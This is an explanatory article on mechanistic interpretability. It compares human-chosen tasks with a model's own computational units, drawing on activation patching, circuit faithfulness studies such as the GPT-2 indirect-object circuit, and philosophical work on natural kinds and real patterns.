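# Human-defined tasks and model-native units of computation in neural network interpretability

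## Two ways to choose what to explain in a neural network

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from millions or billions of adjustable numbers rather than from rules that somebody wrote. Developers design the training process, which sets these numbers, and the resulting network can work well without anyone understanding how. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find out what computations a trained network performs. Much of its recent work is on language models, the networks behind chatbots.

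In a top-down study, researchers first pick a behaviour, such as adding two numbers or matching a verb to its subject, and then look for the parts of the model that produce it. In bottom-up discovery, they search the model for recurring parts or behaviours without choosing a behaviour in advance, and later investigate what these do. The review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) makes nearly the same distinction between reverse engineering, in which researchers take a network apart and study the role of each component, and "concept-based" interpretability, in which they start with the roles and look for components that fill them.

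Not all authors use the labels this way. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes all of mechanistic interpretability as bottom-up, because it starts from small components such as neurons. But for comparing human tasks with a model's own parts, a study of how a model matches verbs to subjects is top-down even if it examines every neuron, because the researchers chose the behaviour before they looked inside the model.

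### Inside a language model

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Most language models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector (a list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands long) and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. Attention heads in each layer bring information from earlier positions to the current one. In "The keys to the cabinet", a head might carry the information that "keys" is plural to "cabinet", where the model predicts the verb. The layer's MLP (multilayer perceptron) then processes each position separately. Each neuron in the MLP takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector and applies a simple nonlinear function to it.

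Rai and colleagues write the update for the token at position $i$ in layer $l$ as

$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l,$$

where $h$ is the token's vector, $a$ the contribution of the attention heads and $f$ that of the MLP. Each layer adds to the vector and never replaces it. Researchers therefore picture the successive vectors as one channel running the length of the model, the residual stream, from which every component reads and to which every component writes. After the last layer the model converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token.

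A model's weights are numbers that training sets and that stay the same for every input, while its activations are numbers it computes anew for each input. During training, the loss measures how badly the model predicted the next token, and it is higher when the model gave the correct token a lower probability. The gradient gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight changed slightly, and training repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. Interpretability researchers also use gradients to estimate how much each component influences an output without intervening on the components one at a time.

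This procedure doesn't force the model to keep each idea in one place. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this word is plural" or "this text is French". Many neurons respond to several unrelated kinds of input, contrary to the natural first guess that each neuron would represent one feature, so a list of neurons is a poor guide to what a model represents. Sharkey and colleagues report that attention heads also respond to unrelated kinds of input. The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network can represent more features than its vectors have dimensions, as long as each feature is rarely active. Under this hypothesis, a feature is a direction in the space of activations, meaning a particular combination of many neurons. A thousand-dimensional space has room for only a thousand directions at right angles to one another,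 but it has room for far more that are nearly at right angles, and features that are seldom active together seldom interfere. According to the same review, it remains open whether superposition is true of networks or merely a useful way to think about them.

### Removing parts and swapping activations

Ablation is the simplest way to learn what a component does. Researchers replace the component's activations during a run with zeros, or with their average over many inputs, and observe how the output changes. If a model can no longer choose between "is" and "are" after researchers ablate a certain head, that head presumably contributed to the choice. But a component may carry many kinds of information at once, and ablation removes them all, so the result gives little indication of which one mattered.

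Activation patching is more selective. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". The experimenter first runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt, replacing one component's activations with those saved from the same component. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the component carries information about which landmark the prompt names. Repeating this across the model shows where that information is.

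Which parts the test finds depends on the other prompt. If the experimenter had patched in activations from "Il Colosseo è dentro", the test would have located the parts that register the language of the text. The test also misses parts that register what the two prompts share. For example, swapping activations between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" can find parts that handle the person, but not parts that register that the answer should be a country.

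The direction of the swap matters too. Copying a component's activations from an intact run into a spoiled one tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying them from the spoiled run into the intact one tests whether it is necessary. If the behaviour requires two components to both be intact, restoring only one achieves nothing, but spoiling either one breaks the behaviour. If either component is enough, restoring one brings the behaviour back, but spoiling only one has no effect. Real models contain this second arrangement. When an experimenter disables the heads a model usually relies on, backup heads take over, which makes the usual heads look less important than they are.

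Researchers use these tools to assemble circuits. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that they claim carries out a given behaviour. To check the claim, they ablate everything outside the circuit and measure its faithfulness, which is how closely what remains behaves like the full model.

### How prompts and a measure make a task

Subject–verb agreement sounds like a single, well-defined task. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, set it up in the usual way, with pairs of prompts. "The book on the table" calls for a singular verb and "The books on the table" for a plural one. Their measure for a prompt $x$ is

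$$M(x) = P(\text{singular verbs} \mid x) - P(\text{plural verbs} \mid x),$$

and the behaviour to explain is the rise in $M$ when "book" takes the place of "books". To test a circuit, they hold every connection outside it at the activations it had for "books" and let only the connections inside respond to "book". Faithfulness is the rise that the circuit produces divided by the rise in the full model:

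$$\Phi = \frac{M_{\text{circuit}}(\text{book}) - M_{\text{circuit}}(\text{books})}{M_{\text{model}}(\text{book}) - M_{\text{model}}(\text{books})}.$$

For example, if $M$ rises by 0.40 in the full model and by 0.36 in the circuit, faithfulness is 0.9. In practice, the task consists only of these prompt pairs and this number, and leaves out anything else people mean by agreement.

The circuit found for a task can depend on the prompts. Wu and colleagues took a thousand agreement prompts built on different sentence patterns and found a circuit for each in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers use as a standard test subject. The patterns fell into two groups, with heavy overlap between circuits in the same group and almost no shared connections between circuits from different groups.

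Wu and colleagues also tested whether a circuit found on one prompt would work on another. One circuit came from "The senators like to watch television shows and", the other from "The teachers the parent", and they shared about 13 per cent of their combined connections. On the teachers prompt, the full model scored 0.12 in favour of the right verb form, and the circuit found on that prompt scored 0.07. The senators circuit scored −0.22, which favours the wrong form. They take this to mean that the senators circuit pushed the model the wrong way. That may be too strong, because the test holds the rest of the model at its activations for the opposite prompt, so a circuit that did nothing could also leave a negative score. Either way, the senators circuit failed on the teachers prompt. The teachers circuit largely worked on the senators prompt, scoring 0.26 against the full model's 0.35.

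Changing the measurement can have as large an effect as changing the prompts. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, a 2023 study of metrics and methods, found that varying the metric or the way of corrupting a prompt could lead to different interpretations. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, demonstrate this more cleanly on a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, where the right answer was known in advance. The program reports, at each position in a string, what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x. One of its connections carries nothing useful except the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Overwriting that connection with zeros makes the program fail, which suggests that the connection belongs in the circuit. But if it is overwritten with activations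 from another string, nothing changes, which suggests that it doesn't belong. Both answers are correct, but for different questions, depending on whether working out positions counts as part of the task. Miller and colleagues conclude that "the task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology."

A difference between two circuits may mean less than their overlap scores suggest. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) kept the task fixed and varied only how common the words in the prompts were. The model had to copy from a repeated sequence, producing D after A B C D … A B C. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, and the circuits for rare and common words had visibly different connections. Yet connections found only with rare words also helped on common ones, and vice versa. In every model but the smallest, a core shared by most of the word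 groups recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement gave the same result. The team also trained small transformers that demonstrably used two separate rules, and their tests detected that difference, so the main result is less likely to be due to insensitive tests.

This does not contradict the agreement result from GPT-2, since changing how common the words are is a smaller change than changing the structure of the sentence. But it means that a difference in connections between two circuits is weak evidence of a difference in mechanism until someone has run one circuit on the other's prompts. Other work also finds overlap between circuits that differ. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports 330 circuits for one task in GPT-2 small, found under varying settings, which together used only 464 of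 the model's 32,491 possible connections. *Query Circuits* (2025) describes a sub-circuit shared by the circuits for one query, for five paraphrases of it, and for the task averaged over many queries.

### The phenomenon comes first

This dependence on the task is consistent with how philosophers of science such as Stuart Glennan and Carl Craver describe mechanisms. They hold that a mechanism is always the mechanism of some phenomenon, and that the phenomenon determines which parts belong to it. For example, the mechanism by which the heart pumps blood includes the muscle of the chambers and the pacemaker tissue that sets their rhythm, while the mechanism behind the sounds heard through a stethoscope is largely the closing of valves. Inspecting the heart's tissue alone would not show where either mechanism ends.

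Researchers must therefore choose a phenomenon before they can find its circuit in a neural network, and a vague choice leaves the circuit vague too. Bottom-up discovery also requires this choice. An algorithm can return a group of neurons that often work together, but calling the group a mechanism means saying what it is a mechanism of, and a person usually supplies that description. Bottom-up discovery can, however, postpone the choice until there is something to look at, which may be very useful if models divide up their work in ways that nobody would think to test for. Sharkey and colleagues cite image models that recognise a fish partly by the fingers of the angler holding it. A researcher looking for a fish-shape circuit would have missed the role of the fingers.

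### From vision models to learned dictionaries

The modern programme took shape in work on vision. In "Zoom In", a 2020 essay, Chris Olah and colleagues proposed studying features, the circuits that connect them, and the extent to which both recur across networks. Researchers began with features, including curve detectors, and one group checked its account of a curve detector by replacing the detector's parts with simple handmade ones.

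From 2022, researchers turned to language models and to tasks they had picked themselves. The best-known result is a circuit in GPT-2 that identifies which of two people in a sentence receives something. Researchers later described circuits for comparing years and for completing the documentation of Python functions. The components in these circuits were mostly whole attention heads and MLP layers, because the architecture already defined them. Later algorithms automated the search for circuits, but a person still had to supply the prompts and the metric.

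Researchers next turned to unsupervised decomposition at scale. Their main tool is the sparse autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct a model's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. By 2024 they had built a dictionary of 16 million entries for GPT-4. They didn't have to list the features beforehand, though the entries depend on the text used to train the dictionary.

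In their 2025 review, Sharkey and colleagues describe unsolved problems with both approaches. They put the human definition of tasks first among the problems of circuit discovery, and they criticize "streetlight interpretability", the habit of studying tasks because they are easy to define. They suggest that it might be better to learn the division into tasks from the model. They also find that the bottom-up approach lacks a satisfactory definition of a feature and an agreed way to divide a network into its basic units.

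Wu and colleagues propose reversing the usual order by defining a task as the set of inputs that engage the same circuit. Nobody yet has a principled way to sort prompts by circuit. With such a method, we might find that "subject–verb agreement" is two tasks, or part of a larger one that grammar books don't name. It is still an open question whether the units a model uses match the tasks people set for it.

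## Tests for whether a unit belongs to the model or to the observer

Suppose an algorithm searches a language model and returns a group of neurons that tend to be active together. The model may use the group as a unit, or the group may exist because of how researchers set up the search. Philosophers have long argued over a similar problem with categories in general. Some categories seem to be natural kinds, which Muhammad Ali Khalidi's *Natural Kinds* describes as the real divisions or groupings in the world, while others exist because people find them useful.

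Jade is a standard example of a category that only partly succeeds. In 1863 the French mineralogist Alexis Damour showed that the name covers two minerals. Jadeite is a silicate of sodium and aluminium, and nephrite is a silicate of calcium, magnesium and iron. They look alike and both are tough enough for fine carving, but jadeite is about 3.3 times as dense as water and nephrite about 3.0 times. Someone who has weighed ten pieces of nephrite can predict the density of an eleventh, but not the density of the next object that a jeweller calls jade. "Jade" therefore supports fewer generalisations than "jadeite" or "nephrite", and mostly ones that matter to carvers and buyers. Similarly, a task such as subject–verb agreement could be a useful name for behaviour that a model produces in two different ways.

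### Clusters that causes hold together

John Locke held that nature makes things alike or different but that sorting them into kinds is "the workmanship of the understanding". Boyd (1991), in *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds*, argues that any category people use for prediction or explanation must nevertheless fit the causes at work in the world. If every sample of a substance so far has behaved in a certain way because of its microscopic structure, we can expect the next sample to do the same only if it shares that structure, and an arbitrary category gives no reason to think it will. How closely a category must fit depends on its use. Boyd expects the definition of "gene" to depend little on convention and that of "fish fork" to depend on it almost entirely. The definition of being legally married in New York State is partly conventional, since the law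 refers both to consent, a psychological matter, and to properly ordained clergy.

Boyd proposes the homeostatic property cluster, a kind consisting of properties that often occur together and the mechanisms that cause them to do so. Members of an animal species, for example, share much of their anatomy and behaviour, and interbreeding helps to keep these traits together. No trait has to be present in every member, and some populations may fall between two species. Boyd thinks a definition should leave the border between species vague, because new species arise through intermediate populations and a sharp border would hide that. On this view, a group of neurons could be a genuine unit even if some of them take part only weakly, but something in the model would have to explain why they are active together.

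The usual objection is that many natural kinds have no such mechanism. Onishi and Serpico (2021), in *Homeostatic Property Cluster Theory without Homeostatic Mechanisms*, report Matthew Slater's version, which is that elementary particles have very stable properties, yet no mechanism plausibly keeps those properties together. Magnus (2014), in *NK≠HPC*, concludes that Boyd's clusters explain how some natural kinds come about but do not define what a natural kind is. Slater drops the mechanism and requires only that the cluster be stable. Onishi and Serpico reply that this leaves too little to justify some of the inferences scientists make, because those inferences rely on an underlying process. Their point seems right for neural networks too. Neurons that have always been active together may stop doing so on an unfamiliar kind of text, and a researcher who doesn't know what connects them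 can't predict when.

### Where human interests enter

Boyd's account suggests that scientists should split a category that turns out to cover two mechanisms and merge categories that share one. By this rule, jade should be split, and so should memory. Philosopher Carl Craver's *Dissociable Realization and Kind Splitting* recounts the case of H. M., whose surgeons removed his hippocampus on both sides to control life-threatening epilepsy. He could no longer form lasting memories of new events, but he could still learn new motor skills. Such findings led neuroscientists to distinguish declarative memory (for facts and events) from procedural memory (for skills).

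The rule gives an objective answer only if there is an objective way to count mechanisms. Craver argues in *Mechanisms and natural kinds* (2009) that there is not, because convention enters "partly but ineliminably" when scientists decide which mechanisms define a kind, whether two mechanisms are of the same type, and where one mechanism ends and another begins. Onishi and Serpico divide his argument into three problems. The problem of boundaries is that many factors influence a mechanism, and someone must decide which of them count as its parts. The problem of abstraction is that two mechanisms can be the same in outline and different in detail. The third problem is that causes, mechanisms and symptoms do not correspond one to one. Different chains of causes can lead to the same mechanism and symptoms, as in HIV infection, while one cause can produce several mechanisms, as in late syphilis.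 A doctor who wants to prevent a disease might therefore classify cases differently from one who wants to treat it.

The circuits that copy rare and common words in the Pythia models have different connections but seem to work in the same way, so whether they are one mechanism or several depends on how much detail the description includes. Researchers also disagree about what to count as a unit. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four objects called "features": single neurons, directions in activation space, entries in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, and the nodes of a circuit. The paper attributes this variety to a real disagreement about the right level of analysis.

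One reply to Craver is that his conclusion depends on defining a mechanism narrowly, as a bounded set of parts organised to do something. Khalidi proposes treating natural kinds as highly connected points in a network of causes, which need not have neat boundaries. Onishi and Serpico argue that this approach also depends on human interests, because drawing the network involves choices.

A better reply to Craver is that his argument gives good reason to think every classification depends on human interests, but not that all classifications are equally good. Sorting stones by density is a human decision, but once someone has made it, jadeite and nephrite differ regardless of what anyone prefers.

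John Dupré goes further and treats the variety of classifications as a fact about the world. His promiscuous realism holds that the same things can be sorted in many ways, that each way can reflect real similarities, and that our interests determine which one we use. A biologist who studies pollination may group hummingbirds with bees, and one who studies descent will not, but both groupings rest on facts about the animals. In *Promiscuous Realism*, Dupré (1996) grants that the evolution, ecology and form of organisms are connected, but sees no good reason to expect that classifying by each would give the same groups. He allows that it might have if organisms had simple structural essences, as people generally suppose chemical kinds do.

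Dupré was replying to Robert Wilson's paper *Promiscuous Realism*, and reused its title. Wilson accepts that Dupré had good reason to argue from debates about species, but thinks the argument fails to defeat the views it was aimed at, namely that natural kinds have essences and that they fit into one unified scheme. He thinks a single conception of species that integrates the different approaches remains a real alternative to Dupré's many groupings. Interpretability researchers can partly test which view fits a given model. If methods that group neurons, weights and predictions all find much the same units, that favours an integrated account of the model. If each finds different units and all of them are useful, Dupré's view fits better.

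### Patterns and compression

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) counts a pattern in data as real if some description of the data is shorter than a bit-by-bit list, whether or not anyone has found that description. This criterion doesn't mention mechanisms. For example, an image made of 900 dots, each black or white, takes 900 bits to send dot by dot. If the image consists of regular black and white bars with a few stray dots, sending the rule for the bars and a list of exceptions takes fewer bits. Calling the image "F" and sending one letter doesn't help, because a system with a name for every possible 900-dot image would need names as long as the images.

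A real pattern also does not have to be made of fixed parts. Dennett's example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off according to how many of their neighbours are on. Some groups of five cells, called gliders, seem to travel across the grid. No cell moves, but treating gliders as moving objects makes the grid much easier to predict, as long as they don't hit anything.

Two people can find different patterns in the same data. Dennett imagines Jones, who uses a simple rule and accepts many errors, and Brown, who uses a complicated rule and makes fewer. Both make money betting on what comes next. Dennett thinks that in some cases nothing further would settle which pattern is right. He also describes two people who agree exactly on what a machine will do but disagree about which program it is running, and therefore about which of its outputs are errors. He thinks the question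 of which program it is really running has no answer.

Critics object that this counts too many patterns as real, since there are endless ways to divide data into pattern and noise. A more specific difficulty for interpretability is that a pattern in a system's behaviour can be real without any matching part inside the system. Dennett accepts this for beliefs, and contrasts his view with that of Jerry Fodor, who thought beliefs must correspond to structures in the brain. Researchers who claim to have found a mechanism need something closer to Fodor's standard, because a model may follow the rule of subject-verb agreement very closely through many small processes, none of which implements the rule.

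### Six tests for a proposed unit

Some philosophers have begun to work on interpretability directly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat the field as a natural science whose objects happen to be artificial, and look for the variables that a model itself uses. The older debates supply ways to check whether a proposed variable is the model's own:

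1. Recurrence: the unit appears on many different inputs.
2. Intervention: changing or removing the unit has the effect that its description predicts.
3. Prediction: the description forecasts the model's behaviour on new inputs.
4. Rediscovery: other random seeds, methods and settings find the unit again.
5. Compression: the unit shortens the description of the model.
6. Coverage: together with other units, it explains part of the computation on a large share of ordinary inputs.

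The tests of recurrence and prediction both come from Boyd's link between kinds and induction. Recurrence is weak evidence by itself. If all the French pages in a sample came from one website, neurons that respond to the site's layout would recur on every French page, and researchers might mistake them for a unit that detects French until they tried French text from elsewhere. Dennett's example of bettors suggests a way to score predictions. A description can be wrong fairly often and still pass if someone using it would beat the odds. The result also depends on which property is being predicted, as "jade" predicts toughness well but density badly.

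The intervention test draws on Craver's account of mechanisms, in which a part belongs to a mechanism because it contributes to the phenomenon. A unit can predict well and still fail this test. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but holding its needle still doesn't stop the storm, and a neuron might likewise predict a plural verb without helping to produce it. Passing the test can also mislead, because ablating a component that almost every computation passes through will disrupt verb agreement along with everything else. The prediction therefore needs to specify what should change and what shouldn't. A failed intervention doesn't prove that the model never uses the unit, because backup components may have taken over.

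Craver's argument also motivates testing whether a unit can be rediscovered. If a unit disappears when researchers change a setting, it depends partly on their choice. Researchers should keep two versions of this test separate. Rerunning a search on the same model with a new random seed checks whether the search is reliable. Training a second model from a different starting point checks whether training tends to produce the unit, though a unit missing from the second model could still be real in the first. The evidence from comparisons between models is mixed. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) cites work that found similar circuits in several language models, and other work in which models with different starting points may have implemented different circuits.

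Agreement between searches is weaker evidence when the methods share an assumption. For example, if they all favour units with few active parts, they might agree because of that preference. Dupré's view is also a reason for caution about disagreement, since two methods that find different units may both have found real ones.

The compression test is Dennett's criterion with the model's weights or activations in place of the dots. If $L$ is the length of a description in bits, $M$ the model and $U$ a set of proposed units, the units pass when

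$$L(U) + L(M \mid U) < L(M).$$

The first term is the number of bits needed to describe the units. The second is the number needed to describe everything about the model that the units leave out. Suppose it takes 10,000 bits to describe a layer directly. Units that take 2,000 bits to describe and leave 7,000 bits of exceptions give a total of 9,000 bits, which is 1,000 shorter. Units that take 5,000 bits and leave the same exceptions bring the total to 12,000 bits, which is longer than the direct description, however easy the units are to interpret. Ayonrinde and colleagues had already applied this idea to sparse autoencoders in a 2024 paper, *Interpretability as compression*. However, the length of a description depends on the language it is written in. Dennett notes that the bars in his images become almost impossible to see when someone rewrites the dots as hexadecimal digits, and researchers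 must likewise choose a format in which to describe a network.

Coverage matters because of the dispute between Dupré and Wilson. For Dupré, a category can be real even if it serves only one purpose, so a few convincing units show little about how the rest of the model works. An integrated account would need units that apply widely. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) argues that the sparse autoencoder features in prominent demonstrations may not be typical, and that the existence of some interpretable features does not imply that most are interpretable. High coverage alone does not make a set of units useful. A dictionary with a separate entry for every input would cover everything without shortening the description or predicting anything about a new input. A unit that handles one rare behaviour might also pass every other test but add almost nothing to coverage.

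### Why units might match human categories

A unit could pass all six tests without matching anything people have a name for. Eric Michaud, who co-proposed the quanta hypothesis that models learn discrete skills, gives one reason to expect some units to match. Language models learn from text people wrote, and if a writer goes through certain steps to produce a sentence, a model may need to learn something like those steps to predict the sentence well.

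According to John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, very different learners should arrive at the same summaries of much of the world, regardless of who wrote the text they learn from. For example, a gas contains an enormous number of moving molecules, but a few quantities, such as temperature and pressure, summarize nearly everything about it that matters at a distance. The hypothesis is that much of the world can be summarized in this way. *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction of the manifest image* offers a related account of people, in which human learning consists of extracting Dennett's real patterns from sensory data. If networks learn in a similar way from data about the same world, we should expect at least some overlap between what they learn and what people learn.

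These arguments support shared concepts more strongly than shared mechanisms. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) distinguishes what a model represents (the contents) from the internal structures that carry it (the vehicles). Two systems may both represent whether a noun is plural but use that information in different ways.

There is some direct evidence that model features match human categories in content. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) reports sparse-autoencoder features for five language families and three non-linguistic categories that were significantly more active on prompts from their category than on random prompts. Because a user of this system starts by requesting features for a named category, the result shows that features matching some human categories exist, but not how many other features match none.

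Developers may also create a match between human-defined tasks and a model's units, since many train their chatbots further on examples of tasks such as summarising and translating. Ian Hacking raised a similar issue about people, who may change in response to how others classify them. Hacking (1991), in *On Boyd*, welcomed the theory of property clusters but resisted extending natural kinds to human kinds. Boyd answered that classifications change things only through ordinary causes, and that the resulting kinds can still be real. By the same reasoning, if training on labelled translations gave a model a distinct translation unit, the unit would belong to the model even though people had caused it to form.

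### Why they might not

The main reason to doubt that human-defined tasks match a model's own units is that training rewards prediction. A weight change that lowers the loss will tend to survive whether or not it fits the boundary between two tasks. If one component can help with copying names, closing brackets and continuing lists, training gives no reward for keeping three separate ones. Nor does it reward combining different sentence patterns under "agreement" if they are easier to handle by different routes. Text also contains many regularities that help prediction but that nobody teaches or names, such as the boilerplate on web pages.

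The categories people use for tasks need not describe how human minds work, which also weakens Michaud's argument. Most speakers match verbs to subjects without being able to state the rule, which grammarians wrote down to describe what speakers say. Even a model that had copied the steps in a speaker's mind might have no part that corresponds to the grammarian's category. Similarly, people used the single word "memory" for centuries before patients such as H. M. gave neuroscientists reason to distinguish several kinds.

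## Finding the indirect object in GPT-2, a task chosen by researchers

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary", the indirect object of "gave". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out how GPT-2 small predicts this name, and their study became the standard example of top-down work on a language model. They chose indirect object identification because it is a meaningful task in English and a short procedure solves it: list the names so far, drop any name that appears twice, and output the one that remains.

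### The sentences and the score

Wang and colleagues wrote 15 sentence templates and filled them with random names, places and objects. Each template came in two name orders, so the right answer was sometimes the first name and sometimes the second. They scored the model by its logit difference. A logit is the number a model assigns to a token before it converts these numbers into probabilities, and for the example sentence

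$$\text{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \text{logit}(\text{John}) = \ln\frac{P(\text{Mary})}{P(\text{John})}.$$

GPT-2 small's logit for the right name exceeded its logit for the wrong name by an average of 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. The model gave the right name the higher probability in 99.3 per cent of cases. This score ignores every word except the two names, although the right name had an average probability of only 49 per cent. The task therefore doesn't cover how the model comes to produce a name rather than some other word.

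For comparison, the team filled the same templates with three unrelated names, as in "When Anna and Paul went to the store, Tom gave a drink to". These sentences keep the grammar but repeat no name, so they have no right answer. To ablate a head, the team replaced its output with its average over such sentences, which removes information about which name appeared twice but keeps the information that a name should come next.

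Wang and colleagues found the circuit with a method they called path patching. Ordinary activation patching changes a head's output for every later component that uses it, while path patching changes it only along the direct route to one chosen destination. The experimenter first runs the model on the original sentence and on a three-name sentence, saving the activations from both. In a third run, the experimenter gives the head under test its output from the three-name sentence, holds all other heads at their original outputs, and records what the destination computes. In a fourth run, the experimenter changes only the destination, giving it the recorded value. If the logit difference falls, the route matters. Wang and colleagues started from the model's output, found the heads that affect it directly, then the heads that affect those, and so on back to the input.

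### One sentence through the circuit

The circuit contains 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads, in seven classes. When the model reaches the second "John", three duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and record its position. Two previous-token heads copy the first "John" onto the next word, "went", and four induction heads use that copy to find the same place. Induction heads usually help a model continue a repeated sequence by predicting B after A if A B has occurred before, but here their output indicates where the first "John" is.

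At the final "to", four S-inhibition heads (S for subject) copy this information from the second "John" and use it to make the three name-mover heads attend less to "John". The name movers attend mostly to "Mary" and raise the logit of whichever name they attend to. Two negative name movers lower the logit of the name they attend to, which Wang and colleagues suggest may protect the model from confident mistakes. The last eight heads are backups. When the team knocked out all three name movers, the backups limited the fall in the logit difference to 5 per cent.

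The S-inhibition heads could be passing on the name to avoid or the place to avoid. To separate these, the team patched in activations from sentences where the two conflicted, and found that the logit difference was roughly

$$2.31\,s_{\text{position}} + 0.99\,s_{\text{name}},$$

where each $s$ is 1 if that signal is correct and −1 if it points to the other person, and $s_{\text{name}}$ is 0 if the name is unrelated. Position therefore counts more than twice as much as the name. The three-step procedure that motivated the study mentions only names, so the experiments showed something that the researchers had not put into their hypothesis.

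### What a chosen task makes possible

That result depended on knowing the right answer in advance. The team could design sentences that changed the position but kept the name, and measure the effect of each change on one scale. With arbitrary web text, it would be unclear what to change or what result to expect. The fixed score also revealed surprises, such as the negative name movers and the backups.

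A definite hypothesis also makes predictions that could prove false. If GPT-2 relies on detecting repetition, then repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors. The researchers inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day", and the model gave the wrong name the higher probability 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. When they inserted a sentence with an extra "John" instead, the error rate was only 0.4 per cent, so the added length did not explain the increase.

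Wang and colleagues held the circuit to three standards. On faithfulness, it came within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, or 87 per cent of its performance. On minimality, every head changed the score by at least 1 per cent of the original once the team had removed a suitable set of other heads. Completeness asks whether the circuit $C$ and the model $M$ stay alike when both lose the same heads $K$:

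$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)| \text{ should be small for every } K \subseteq C,$$

where $F$ is the average logit difference. If a model contained two identical circuits side by side, either one alone would be faithful but not complete. The 26-head circuit did well when the team removed random heads or whole classes. When they searched for the most damaging sets, the gap reached 3.09, so the circuit leaves out something that the model can use.

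Measuring faithfulness alone would not have revealed this. A simpler circuit of 13 heads came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the 26-head circuit did, but was much easier to prove incomplete. The head count also leaves out the MLPs, which kept running throughout. When all the MLPs after the first layer were disabled, the model preferred the wrong name.

### Changing the prompt

*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) tested the circuit on sentences that mention "Mary" two or three times, for which the three-step procedure gives no answer or the wrong one. The table gives average logit differences.

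| Mentions of "Mary" | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit with added connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The test itself made the original circuit do far better than the model it was supposed to explain. The circuit includes routes from the second "John" to the duplicate-token heads but none from a repeated "Mary", and the ablation replaced everything on the missing routes with averages. In effect, the circuit received a signal only for the repeated "John", the name to avoid. When Nainani and colleagues restored the routes from the repeated "Mary", the circuit's score fell to about 77 per cent of the full model's. This took 10 extra connections when "Mary" appeared twice and 20 when it appeared three times, but no new heads.

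The same heads therefore handle sentences that the originally described procedure cannot, which suggests that the heads are a better guide to the model than the procedure. But their inputs can differ even within the original templates. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each sentence by finding the signals that made each head attend where it did. In GPT-2 small, the circuits clustered by the order of the names, and the same heads received different signals in different clusters. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, the circuits varied with small changes in wording instead. Averaging over all 15 templates hides these differences. When the researchers translated the task into other languages, the models reused components but often sent language-specific signals between them.

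### Changing the measurement

The 87 per cent figure depends on how the team measured it. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, the median score rose well above 100 per cent, meaning that the circuit gave the right name a larger lead than the full model did. Patching in activations from single three-name sentences instead of averages lowered the score. Calculating a percentage for each sentence and then averaging gave a higher result than dividing one average by the other. Scores also varied so widely between sentences that the circuit was faithful on average but not on many individual sentences. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) likewise found that on the worst inputs, including some with romantic contexts, the circuit's output was far from the full model's.

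Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, examined the roughly 1 per cent of sentences on which GPT-2 small prefers the wrong name. With averages as the replacement values, the circuit made the same choice as the model on 99.5 per cent of the sentences that the model got right, but on only 15 per cent of those it got wrong. It gave the correct name on the other 85 per cent of the model's errors, which made it more accurate than GPT-2 but less faithful as an explanation of the model's behaviour. Errors are often close calls that small disturbances can reverse, so the team also compared them with equally close correct answers, and the gap remained.

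Zhang and colleagues then restored some of the omitted heads at particular positions. On new sentences, agreement on errors rose from 14 to 75 per cent, while agreement on correct answers fell by less than half a percentage point. In one sentence they traced, the model wrongly chose "Courtney" over "Sara" because the restored heads changed what reached the S-inhibition heads and name movers, which were already in the original circuit.

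### Several circuits for one task

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) question whether there is a single circuit to find. They searched GPT-2 for a circuit, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's connections. The two circuits they found had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and each chose the right name every time with all other connections set to zero. They shared only 96 connections, about 4 per cent of their combined total. The team found similar pairs for other standard tasks and concluded that a model can carry out one task through many mechanisms that overlap very little.

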